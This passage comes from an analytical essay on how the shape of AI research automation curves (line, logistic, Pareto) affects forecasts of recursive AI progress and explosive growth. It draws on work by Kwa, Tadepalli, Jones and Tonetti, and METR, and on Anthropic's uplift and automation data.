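This seems unlikely if tasks differ in kind. Suppose 90% of tasks follow a power law with k = 0.9 and the other 10% follow one with k = 0.2, perhaps because they depend on judgement that is hard to train. During the first OOM, AI automates 82% of all tasks. A forecaster who fits a single power law to that first OOM gets k = 0.75 and expects 99% automation after 2.7 OOMs. It takes 5 OOMs, because by then nearly all the remaining tasks are from the slow group. At half an OOM a year, the forecast is almost five years too early. Any mixture of different power laws has a falling clearance rate,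 since the easier kinds of task run out first.

The rate could also rise. The last tasks might share an obstacle, such as poor memory over long projects, and become automatable together once developers remove it. A constant rate is a reasonable compromise between these cases, but Tadepalli has no more evidence for it than Kwa does, and he acknowledges that a constant μ is a particularly important assumption.

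### Whether a benchmark's tail can stand for research

The longest of the 96 tasks took 18.5 hours. Only 15 are longer than four hours, but they account for 74% of the hours in the sample. If you extend Tadepalli's curve from there, about 10% of AI research work consists of tasks longer than 18.5 hours, and therefore longer than any in his data.

The fit within the data isn't stable either. For a true power law, k would be about the same wherever the tail starts. The table gives Tadepalli's estimates for METR's suite and for a METR study of 246 real issues that experienced programmers worked on in their own open-source projects.

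| Tail starts at | METR suite: tasks above this length | METR suite: k | Programmers' issues: k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 27 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| 2 hours | 19 | 0.73 | 1.25 |
| 4 hours | 15 | 1.31 | 1.87 |

In both samples k more than doubles as the starting point moves from one hour to four. This could mean that the clearance rate rises, as it would on a bounded curve, but k would rise in the same way if the real tail were a perfect power law and the samples cut off the long tasks. Both samples do leave out long tasks by design. The study asked programmers for issues that would take at most two hours. METR's suite has 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, and only five have a measured time.

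The effect of weighting tasks by their hours also suggests that long tasks are missing. On a Pareto tail with no upper limit, this weighting lowers k by exactly 1 compared with counting each task once. It lowers k by only 0.43 in METR's suite, from 1.74 to 1.31, and by 0.26 in the programmers' issues. This is probably because a real power law would include a few enormous tasks that take up much of the total time, and small samples with a cap on length don't contain them.

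This matters for a third dataset that Tadepalli cites, GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, the longest taking 605 hours. He gets an index of 1.34 but warns that it isn't directly comparable with 1.31 because it counts each task once. Subtracting 1 gives 0.34, which is below his range for k. With his other inputs at their baseline values, the capability ratio would be 0.9 and the condition would fail. The estimate is crude, since it rests on the upper quartile and the maximum, and few of the tasks resemble AI research. Still, it suggests that his range for k doesn't extend low enough.

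METR's tasks also differ from research in having a clear scope, automatic scoring and little need for outside context. METR rates each task on 16 features that make real work messy, and the average task has about three of them. Tadepalli points out that he needs only the slope of the tail, which wouldn't change if METR's times were all too short by the same factor. But messiness probably lengthens long projects by a larger factor than short ones, which would make the real tail thicker than the measured one.

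The assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI may be the weakest. Tadepalli supports it with a model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which AI has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. This is plausible for long programming tasks, but less so for deciding which experiment to run next, which may take an expert ten minutes and still be very hard for AI. If 5% of research hours went on short tasks like this, longer time horizons would not automate them. The ceiling on research output would stop rising, and the capability condition would fail however quickly time horizons grew.

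## How each curve turns partial automation into faster progress

Tadepalli's conditions apply to a power law, but on any automation curve, AI's help to researchers speeds up progress while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it. The shape of the curve affects which is stronger, and when.

Kwa's equation for algorithmic progress makes the curves easy to compare if physical compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Effective compute then grows only because algorithms improve, at the rate

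growth rate of E = g0 × (1 − f)^(−α) × E^(−β)

E is now a multiple of its starting level, and g0 is the growth rate at that level without help from AI. As before, α is the return to research labour and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The conditions and worked figures below are original calculations from this equation, except where a source is cited.

When the natural log of E rises by one unit, harder ideas lower the log of the growth rate by β. Automation raises it by α times the clearance rate, f′/(1 − f). Growth therefore accelerates when

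α × clearance rate > β

This condition is hard to meet at Kwa's parameter values. He puts α between about 0.1 and 0.35, and β between 0.3 and 1. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.65, near the middle of both ranges, the clearance rate has to exceed 3.25. A 10% increase in effective compute would then have to automate 27% of the remaining tasks.

### Where acceleration begins

On a straight line, the clearance rate is 1 divided by the distance left to full automation, in natural log units. The rate grows without limit as that distance shrinks, so acceleration always begins eventually, but only within the last α/β units. At the values above, that is the last 0.31 units, where effective compute is within a factor of about 1.4 of what full automation requires. By then, AI can already perform 98% of tasks with GATE's default slope, and 97% on the slightly steeper top segment of Davidson's default table.

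Other curves that reach 100% behave in much the same way. The AI Futures Model's logistic with a 105% ceiling is still rising when it reaches 100%, so its last stretch is almost straight. With 1/v at 2.85, acceleration again begins within a factor of about 1.4 of the end. Korinek and Suh's bounded curve with b = 3 has a longer tail, and its clearance rate is three times as high at any distance from the end, so acceleration begins earlier, within a factor of 2.5.

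A Pareto curve has the same clearance rate, k, everywhere, so growth accelerates from the start if αk is greater than β and never accelerates otherwise. On an ordinary logistic, the clearance rate is v × f, which rises toward v. Growth accelerates once αvf exceeds β, which can happen only if αv is greater than β. Over Kwa's ranges, αv is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so his logistic can't sustain acceleration unless inputs grow. This result comes from his parameter values, as his revised note implies, and a logistic with a high enough v or α could accelerate indefinitely.

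| Curve | Clearance rate | When growth accelerates | With α = 0.2 and β = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1/(distance left) | In the last α/β log units | Last factor of 1.4 in compute |
| Bounded, with exponent b | b/(distance left) | In the last bα/β log units | Last factor of 2.5 if b = 3 |
| Logistic with 105% ceiling | Rises without limit near the end | Close to the end | Last factor of 1.4 if 1/v = 2.85 |
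| Pareto | k | Always if αk > β, otherwise never | Only if k > 3.25 |
| Ordinary logistic | v × f | Once αvf > β | Only if v > 3.25 |
| Steps | Zero between steps | Only at the steps | Growth falls by 78% per OOM between steps |

Knowing that growth will eventually accelerate may tell us very little. If thresholds follow a bell curve over log compute, the clearance rate rises without limit, so growth must accelerate at some point. For the bell curve compared with Kwa's logistic earlier, that point is 29 OOMs beyond 50% automation, when the remaining share of tasks is below 10^−48, which is too late to matter in practice.

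With steps, growth jumps whenever AI automates a task, then slows until it automates the next one. In the toy laboratory with ten tasks, automating the ninth at 10^31 FLOP halves the remaining work and raises the growth rate by 15%. AI can't automate the last task until 10^34, and by then growth has fallen to about 1% of its level just after the jump. If effective compute was growing by half an OOM a year at 10^31, the laboratory waits about 118 years for its last task to be automated. The other laboratory, whose last threshold is 10^32, waits 4.6 years. When compute grew steadily, the waits were six years and two years.

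The ratio of α to β can matter as much as the curve. Tadepalli's baseline figures imply that the remaining share falls by about 1.26% for each 1% improvement in AI efficiency, so k is about 1.26. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.65, this tail gives an αk/β of 0.4, and growth slows. Tadepalli's figures imply an α/β of 1.07 instead of 0.31, which raises αk/β to 1.35. He also lets tasks substitute for one another a little, which raises it to 3.45. He and Kwa would therefore reach different conclusions even if they used the same curve.

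One reason is that Kwa credits most research progress to compute, which is fixed here, while Tadepalli leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Tadepalli also lists published estimates of the returns to software research, with central values from about 0.8 to 4. One estimate for language models is 1.89. If α/β were that high, the straight line would accelerate over the last factor of 6.6 in compute, and so would the fastest logistics in Kwa's range.

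### How much time the feedback saves

AI can save time even if growth doesn't accelerate, because growth that is slowing down may still be much faster than it would have been without AI's help.

The simplest case is a straight line with β = 0, so that ideas never get harder. As compute rises, the remaining share falls evenly from its starting value to zero. The time needed for each small step along the line is proportional to the remaining share raised to the power α. Averaged over the whole line, this gives

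crossing time = (time at the starting growth rate) × 1/(1 + α)

If α is 0.2, a crossing that would have taken ten years takes 8.3. The growth rate becomes infinite at the end of the crossing, but this saves little time because little of it is left by the time growth is very fast. Even if α were 1, so that doubling research labour doubled the pace of progress, the feedback would only halve the crossing time.

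The next table compares three curves using a more realistic β. At the start, AI can perform 37.5% of AI research tasks, and algorithms improve at Kwa's starting pace of fivefold a year. The values α = 0.35 and β = 0.3 are at the ends of Kwa's ranges that most favour the feedback. The logistic has 1/v = 1.5, the line has the same slope at 50%, and the Pareto curve has k = 0.3, so it reaches 50% at almost the same compute as the others. Physical compute and human staff stay fixed throughout. In the last column, AI's help also stays at its starting level.

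| Curve | OOMs to 99% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Years to 99% | Years to 99% without extra AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.6 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Logistic | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 18.5 |
| Pareto | 6.0 | 0.5 | 7.3 | 44 | 127 |

All three curves reach 50% automation after half a year, and progress up to then doesn't show which curve applies. On the straight line, growth falls to 69% of its starting rate at about 81% automation and then recovers. By 99% automation, algorithms are improving nearly tenfold a year on the straight line, but only twofold on the logistic and by 12% on the Pareto curve.

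The feedback saves the most time on the Pareto curve, about two thirds, compared with less than a third on the line. On a long-tailed curve, AI spends far longer doing most but not all of the work, so it has more time to speed up progress. The long tail also delays full automation, because the last tasks take so long to automate.

The dates depend on the starting pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's accuracy in predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. At this pace, every time in the table would be 1.7 times as long. The paper notes that a fuller measure would also cover what models can do after training.

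At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, software feedback alone is very slow. Going from 37.5% to 99% automation takes more than 5,000 years on his logistic, and reaching 100% takes about 64 years on a straight line with the same slope at 50%. Yet Kwa's full model has a median date of 2032 for 99%, because it includes continued growth in physical compute and staff. Extra physical compute speeds up research directly and also moves AI along the automation curve without using up any of the easier ideas.

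### Why the multiplier cannot be infinite

The common equation allows two kinds of infinity. With a straight-line automation curve, the growth rate becomes infinite when f reaches 1, although effective compute is still finite. With a Pareto curve where αk is greater than β, the growth rate is finite at any given level of compute, but compute becomes infinite in a finite time. Neither could happen in reality, because both require an unlimited supply of AI labour.

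In METR's note, Kwa's model gives each automated task C × S/f of AI labour, which is effective compute divided among the tasks AI can perform. He then drops this term because he assumes that people are always the slower part of the process. That assumption is reasonable when people still do a third of the work, but not when they do a millionth of it.

As in Tadepalli's model, a finite supply of AI labour caps the multiplier. If AI supplies 99 times as much labour as the human staff and tasks are perfect complements, the multiplier reaches its maximum of 100 at 99% automation. With α = 0.2, progress is then only 2.5 times as fast as with no automation.

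The cap greatly weakens the straight line's final acceleration. With GATE's default slope and β = 0.65, acceleration begins at 98% automation and AI labour runs short at 99%. Between those points, the growth rate rises by about 4%. A much larger AI workforce would make the acceleration stronger, but it would still occupy only the last 0.13 OOMs of the line.

After that, progress depends on how quickly AI labour grows. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual model of this stage, in which better algorithms let developers run more AI researchers on the same chips. If the efficiency of running AI improves as fast as that of training it, as Kwa assumes, AI labour rises in proportion to E. Research then accelerates if α exceeds β, which is Tadepalli's efficiency condition in another notation. Only a small part of Kwa's ranges satisfies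 this condition, with α at least 0.3 and β below 0.35. In the rest of those ranges, software progress slows after full automation unless physical compute keeps growing.

The need to run experiments also limits progress. In Kwa's equation, more labour can always partly make up for a shortage of compute. On his fastest trajectories, which automate most AI research by about 2030, each human or AI coder has much less compute than coders have today. If research instead needs experiments in fixed proportion to labour, the multiplier would stop rising long before AI labour ran short.

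Delays impose another limit. In a paper on the mathematics of intelligence explosions, Ord argues that growth can't head towards infinity at a finite date unless the time each pass through the feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. He also describes an intermediate case in which growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. The common equation leaves out the length of the loop by treating each improvement as available to researchers immediately, but in practice developers have to train, test and deploy a new system first.

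### Growth in simulations of the whole economy

In GATE, the feedback works through the whole economy's investment in compute, and growth speeds up much earlier on the curve. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that world output can grow by more than 20% a year in the default simulation when AI can perform only 30% of tasks. Explosive growth, which they define as above 30% a year, requires AI to be able to perform close to 50–70% of tasks. Across the settings Epoch AI tried, *GATE* gives growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year, with the sharpest acceleration at high levels of automation.

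Growth in GATE can become very fast well before full automation, partly because its tasks can substitute for one another to some degree. At 30% automation, one more OOM of compute raises automation to about 45% on the default line. With unlimited AI labour, that step raises the ceiling on what labour can produce by 28% if tasks are perfect complements, and by 87% at GATE's elasticity of substitution of 0.61. If compute grows by an OOM a year or more, the ceiling rises that much in a year or less.

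Potlogea and Ho call the default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 "far too aggressive to be plausible". They add three assumptions that slow growth: the uncertain investors and immobile workers described earlier, and developers who capture only part of the value of their research. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can perform 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. They conclude that bottlenecks slow growth less than they had expected.

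This conclusion holds only for the straight line. Potlogea and Ho varied how strongly tasks bottleneck each other, and in the braked version investors gave a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30%, but the true curve still ran straight to 100%. They didn't test a curve where automating the last tenth of tasks takes as many OOMs as automating the first nine tenths. GATE also can't represent a software intelligence explosion as people usually imagine it. Potlogea and Ho say this would require the whole economy to grow by more than 1,000% a year, because GATE ties software progress to output growth.

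One objection to explosive growth is that task thresholds may be spread over so many OOMs that automation arrives slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider nine objections to explosive growth, including the pace of automation, and judge that none decisively rules it out. But they also cite uncertainty about the rate of automation as one reason high confidence is unwarranted, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

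Slow automation directly weakens only one of the three parts of Erdil and Besiroglu's case: the surge in output when AI automates many tasks within a short period, which they say may be temporary. The other two parts rely on AI that can substitute for people across most or all of the economy. Investment can then increase the workforce, much as it increases the stock of machines. In one calculation, they estimate that enough hardware to match one worker would cost about $15,000. At that cost, output grows by more than 30% a year if the economy saves at least 20% of its income. This result doesn't depend on how long AI took to reach that stage, so widely spread thresholds would delay explosive growth without preventing it.

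The common framework shows when the objection succeeds. If human labour is the bottleneck and AI labour is plentiful, output grows at the clearance rate times the growth rate of log compute. With compute growing by half an OOM a year, explosive growth (above 30% a year) requires a clearance rate above 0.23. A straight line always reaches that rate 1.9 OOMs before full automation, however many OOMs it spans. Even if the thresholds were spread over 15 OOMs and automation took 30 years, growth would be explosive in the last four years. With GATE's default slope, explosive growth begins at 71% automation, close to the simulated figure of 50–70%, though GATE's compute grows at a different pace.

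On a Pareto curve with k below 0.23, explosive growth never begins. Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual tail, with k at about 0.03, is far below this threshold. On a logistic curve at the slow end of Kwa's range, explosive growth begins only at about 96% automation. So a wide spread of automation thresholds prevents explosive growth only if the curve has a thick tail and compute growth doesn't speed up. If compute grew by two OOMs a year, a quarter of that clearance rate would be enough for explosive growth.

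### Weak links and the last few per cent

Economists who expect slower growth mostly emphasize the last tasks to be automated. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call these weak links, because when tasks are complementary, the scarcest one limits output. Their 2026 paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, sets the elasticity of substitution at 0.3, about half of GATE's value. In one extreme thought experiment, AI does all cognitive work, worth a third of US output, with infinite productivity. Output rises by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, but more than triples at 0.75. The calculation holds everything else fixed, so it doesn't count what people released from cognitive work might produce elsewhere.

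Jones and Tonetti also measure how much past growth came from automation. Machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in business productivity since then would not have happened. Better machines for already automated tasks would have made little difference, because the tasks people still did would have held back output.

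Their figures also give an automation curve over time, with machines performing 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share not yet automated shrank by 1.6% to 1.9% a year in each period, close to the constant-fraction rule that Aghion and colleagues assumed. But Jones and Tonetti got these percentages by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation were half as high, the minimum advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

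To project forward, they fit an S-shaped pattern of task difficulty to this history and give it three endings. In one, machines perform every task by a finite date. In another, people keep 3% of tasks forever. In their baseline, which lies between these, the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. All three are meant to fit the same history, since the data to 2023 can't show what happens to the last few per cent of tasks.

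If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth in the baseline case is only 2.5% a year by 2075. With full automation, growth eventually explodes. With 3% of tasks permanently left to people, it rises for a time and then falls to a low rate set by how fast people improve. In a faster scenario, where the whole economy automates like the computer industry, growth becomes infinite around 2060, but still only once machines take over the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti label the draft preliminary and say its numbers may change.

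In their model, ideas become harder to find quite quickly, but each idea improves machines by a large amount. Together, these assumptions mean that for each 1% rise in machine productivity, the same research effort improves machines 0.73% more slowly in the historical scenario and 0.30% more slowly in the fast one. These figures are equivalent to β, and both fall within Kwa's range of 0.3 to 1. The large differences in the forecasts must therefore come mainly from other assumptions, such as how much AI research differs from the economy as a whole and how fast compute grows.

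Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of weak links. His example is a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly but still needs a person to decide which matrix to invert. His conclusion fits a straight line or a logistic with perfect complements, where most of the rise in the multiplier comes late. It fits GATE less well, because GATE's tasks substitute for one another more easily and compute grows very quickly.

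*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more dramatic result by assuming that AI has already automated one sector completely. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of other sectors produces a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. Discoveries in one research sector help the others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Both feedback loops help offset β, so a much weaker return to automation in each sector can be enough to produce a singularity.

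Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if task automation advances "sufficiently fast". Much of their disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is about whether it will. Fast automation requires fast-growing compute, a high clearance rate, or both. The trend in AI progress gives some information about compute, but the three endings in Jones and Tonetti's model leave open the clearance rate near the end of the curve.

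### The strength of the feedback today

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback without choosing an automation curve. They ask whether AI progress would speed up if compute and human labour stopped growing. In their model, better algorithms use up the easier ideas, but they also improve AI's capabilities, which helps researchers find new ones. Progress accelerates if, on net, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%.

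This is the same test as before. In Kwa's notation, the two effects add up to 1 − β + α × clearance rate, which must exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the test can be passed at one moment and failed later. A shortage of people, data or compute could weaken the feedback and leave only a temporary period of faster growth.

They measure AI's capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Using reported speed-ups among AI engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. This is about 60% of the required gain, and they say it has been rising lately.

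The estimate is far higher than Kwa's parameters imply. At the midpoints of his ranges, with AI able to perform 37.5% of research tasks, the feedback is 4% of the required strength. At the most favourable values, with AI able to perform 50% of tasks, it is 39%. Some of the difference may arise because research also depends on experiments, so speeding up engineers doesn't speed up research as a whole by the same amount. In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

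Whether 9% becomes 15% depends on the automation curve. If research productivity rises with some fixed power of 1/(1 − f) and the index rises in line with log compute, the clearance rate has to increase to about 1.6 times its present value. If AI can perform 37.5% of tasks today, the clearance rate reaches that level at about 61% automation on either a straight line or an ordinary logistic. It never does on a Pareto curve, where the clearance rate is constant. If the remaining tasks are a mixture of easy and hard kinds, the feedback could weaken from here even as AI takes over more of the work.

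## What data can say about the shape

Suppose forecasters have measured automation perfectly at two levels of effective compute, finding 20% at the lower level and 50% at the higher one. They want to know when AI will be able to perform 99% of tasks. Let d be the distance between the two measurements in log compute. Every family includes a curve that passes exactly through both points. The table gives the distance from the 20% point to three later points, calculated from the formulas rather than estimated from data.

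| Curve | 80% | 90% | 99% | 99%, if d = 1.5 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.0d | 2.3d | 2.6d | 4.0 OOMs |
| Bell-curve (log-normal) thresholds | 2.0d | 2.5d | 3.8d | 5.6 OOMs |
| Logistic | 2.0d | 2.6d | 4.3d | 6.5 OOMs |
| Pareto | 2.9d | 4.4d | 9.3d | 14.0 OOMs |

The straight line, the bell curve and the logistic are all symmetric about 50%, so each reaches 80% 2d after it reached 20%. A third perfect measurement at that point would rule out the Pareto curve but couldn't distinguish between the other three. If d is 1.5 OOMs and compute grows by 1.1 OOMs a year, as Kwa assumes at the start, getting from 50% to 99% takes about 2 years on the straight line, 4.5 on the logistic and 11 on the Pareto curve.

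Real measurements are much less precise than this. If each reading could be wrong by five percentage points, then even assuming a logistic curve, 99% automation could come anywhere from 3.3d to 6.3d after the first reading. That range is wider than the gap between the line and the logistic in the table. Good early data can determine the slope in the middle of the curve, but not the shape of the tail.

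### Kwa's slope and Lifland's doubts

In the comments on Kwa's post, he and Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, discussed how much they could learn from the early data. Kwa thought that even rough guesses about uplift counted against the slowest forecasts. He took an uplift of 1.6 for the start of 2026 from the AI Futures Project's website. Under Amdahl's law, that uplift means 37.5% automation. He assumed that AI could do at most 20% of the work a year earlier. The log odds of automation rise by 0.876 between those two points. Kwa equated this rise with an eightfold increase in time horizon, or a 45-fold increase in effective compute.

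At that slope, AI reaches 95% automation at a time horizon of about 14 years. The AI Futures Project's median requirement for an Automated Coder was a time horizon of 125 years, so Kwa concluded that the project's slowest scenarios were too slow.

The slope in compute depends heavily on the estimate that effective compute grew 45-fold over the year. That estimate implies a 1/v of 4.3, just outside the slow end of Kwa's range. If effective compute instead grew 13-fold, the rate his model starts with, 1/v is 2.9, near the middle of the range. Going from 50% to 99% takes 8.7 OOMs of effective compute in the first case and 5.8 in the second. The curve reaches 99% in late 2031 in both cases if effective compute keeps growing at the rate assumed for 2025, because the log odds then rise by 0.876 every year.

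The date depends on the guesses about automation. If AI could do 10% of the work at the start of 2025 instead of 20%, the log odds rose by 1.69 that year, and automation reaches 99% at the start of 2029. Lifland pointed out that the website's figure of 1.6 was out of date and should be 1.8. With the 2025 guess kept at 20%, that correction raises automation at the start of 2026 to 44% and brings the 99% date forward by about 20 months.

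Lifland's main objection was that forecasters have very little evidence about current uplift or its trend, including whether automation follows a logistic curve and how automation translates into uplift. He doubted that uplift would give much tighter forecasts than time horizons do, though he thought it might do as well or slightly better. After talking it over, he and Kwa agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better basis for forecasts by the end of 2026.

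Kwa accepted that even with good measurements, it would remain uncertain whether later tasks will be as easy to automate as early ones. That uncertainty covers the whole difference between the curves in the table. According to METR's note, testing his model against past data is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

Forecasters also use "uplift" in two senses. A parallel uplift of 2 means that AI helps as much as doubling the staff would. A serial uplift of 2 means that everyone works twice as fast, which helps more, because doubling the staff less than doubles the pace of research. In the AI Futures Model, serial uplift is the square root of parallel uplift, so a researcher who correctly reports working twice as fast is describing a parallel uplift of 4. By Amdahl's law, that corresponds to 75% automation, whereas mistaking the report for a parallel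 uplift of 2 would give 50%.

### Three ways to measure uplift

Kwa proposes three ways to estimate the share of tasks AI can perform today. Researchers could collect transcripts of people using coding agents, then have one judge decide whether the agent succeeded and another estimate how long the task would have taken a person. They could also run randomised trials or ask employees of AI companies how much AI helps them.

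To estimate the velocity, he suggests repeating uplift studies over time, counting how many things AI automates each year, or testing older models on the work people now give to newer ones. He also suggests inferring the distribution of tasks from time horizons, as Tadepalli does to get his tail index.

METR has tried all three ways of measuring the present level. METR (2026) studied transcripts from January 2026 of 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, a coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. Applying Amdahl's law directly to these figures gives 33% to 92% automation. The sessions cover only tasks that people chose to give the agent, so they provide almost no information about the tasks people keep for themselves, which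 make up the tail.

METR's randomised trial in early 2025 gave the opposite impression. Experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Amdahl's multiplier, 1/(1 − f), can't fall below 1, so it can't represent a slowdown. METR has not been able to repeat the trial because many developers no longer want to work without AI, so the most reliable method has become impractical just as automation has started to matter.

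Surveys are still easy to run, but the trial shows that people can badly misjudge their own speed. In a May review of Anthropic's staff survey, METR (2026) also criticised its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* still treats current uplift as something researchers can determine, and its author would shorten their timelines substantially if uplift proved much higher than they expect. A better estimate would help locate AI on the curve. Finding the slope would take a series of estimates, which would have to continue well past 50% to tell us about the tail.

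### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published the newest series, an index of how much of its own AI research and development its Claude models perform. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude had reached AL4, the level at which it "leads", for 26% of the work in August, up from below 1% in February.

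If these two numbers were points on an automation curve, the rise from 1% to 26% would add 3.5 to the log odds in six months, or 7.1 a year, which is eight times the slope that Kwa inferred. If effective compute also grew 13-fold a year, 1/v would be 0.36, and AI would go from 50% to 73% automation with 1.4 times as much compute. The fastest value in Kwa's range requires 4.5 times as much.

Extrapolated from these points at a steady pace of compute growth, the logistic reaches 99% in mid-2027, the straight line in early 2028, and the Pareto curve in early 2034. The logistic is faster than the line here, unlike in the opening example, because both points lie on the lower part of the curve, where it is still getting steeper. A modeller who chooses the logistic as the more cautious option therefore gets the earliest of the three dates.

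All of these dates rest on the mistake of treating "leads" as "automates". At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In Amdahl's law, an automated task takes none of a person's time. This matches AL5, and Anthropic reports no work at that level. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. The same index would put f at zero if only AL5 counts as automated, 26% if AL4 or above counts, and more than 90% if AL3 or above counts.

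Supervision also takes a lot of time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes Anthropic data in which agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. The share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Amdahl's law predicts this pattern when the human part of each task is the bottleneck.

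A better conversion would use the human time that AI saves at each level. If AI saves 80% of the time on work it leads, then it has removed about 46% of all human time if it saves 40% on work where it collaborates, but only 27% if it saves 10% there. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which figure is closer. Most of the work is at the collaborative level, so the result depends more on the time saved there than on the 26%.

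*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. Staff sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack and other internal documents. They sorted the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 at the finest level. Claude then researched how people carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

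Using Claude to rate Claude is a weakness, but its effect on the slope depends on the kind of error. If the rater always overstates the odds by the same factor, every point on a logistic moves up and the slope stays the same. The slope will be wrong if the error changes over time. For example, agents may now leave fuller written records than they did in February, and the ratings rely on those records.

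The rise could also exaggerate how much capability changed. The index records the work AI is actually doing, so some of the increase may come from staff learning to delegate. The index also counts a category as led by AI only once it reaches AL4. If many categories were just below that level in February, a modest improvement could have pushed them past it together, much as jobs become automatable together in Davidson's example of 100 small tasks.

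The index still has an important advantage over a one-off survey, because if Anthropic keeps rating the same 378 categories, outsiders can follow the ones AI has not yet taken over. Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of AI research tasks for a similar purpose. Researchers could report uplift for each task, and companies could sort their usage logs into the same categories.

### What Anthropic's code output implies

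Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. This share doesn't measure f either, because people still decide what to build and check the result. The same post includes a more useful number, code merged per person per day, which in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its 2021–2024 level. A later note by Kwa (2026) tries to work out what that increase implies for researchers' total output.

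Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and that AI helps only with coding. If researchers now produce eight times as much code, uplift in the standard Cobb-Douglas model is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Uplift barely changes if coding and other research work are complements or substitutes. If they are strong complements, producing that much code requires an enormous speed-up in coding, which frees a lot of time for other work. If they are close substitutes, researchers have moved most of their time into coding, so each hour of coding needs a smaller speed-up. In a version where AI helps less with high-stakes code, uplift is 2.3 to 2.7. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, which is 60% automation under Amdahl's law.

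The same data are evidence against the form of Amdahl's law that Kwa used in February. If coding and other research work were perfect complements, code output could at most double, however fast coding became, because researchers would have no use for more. Kwa concludes that the elasticity of substitution between them is probably at least 0.5. If tasks in general had an elasticity of 0.5 and AI labour were unlimited, an uplift of 2.8 would need only 41% automation, compared with 65% for perfect complements. Estimating f from an uplift study therefore requires an assumption about substitution.

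Kwa's note also gives code output for the two previous quarters, which allows a rough estimate of the clearance rate. The last three columns below are calculated from his Cobb-Douglas model and Amdahl's law.

| Quarter | Code per person (2021–2024 = 1) | Uplift | Implied f | Remaining work cleared since the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 37% | n/a |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 58% | 34% |
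| Q2 2026 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 65% | 15% |

The table is very weak evidence for a thick tail. In its figures, the clearance rate fell by more than half just after automation passed 50%, where all the curves in the opening example have it rising or staying constant. But Anthropic's Mythos Preview model arrived in the first quarter, so the figures may reflect a single jump rather than a trend. The table also measures progress per quarter rather than per unit of log compute, and Kwa suggests that the last figure may cover only the first half of its quarter.

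Lines of code are an unreliable measure too. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as before, useful output has risen 4.4-fold instead of 8-fold, and uplift is about 2. Researchers may also be producing code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as code that diagrams a project's dependencies. Kwa thinks uplift below 2 is possible but would require large errors of this kind.

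### METR's assessment of the speed-up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study so far. METR's staff had access to internal data for about 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

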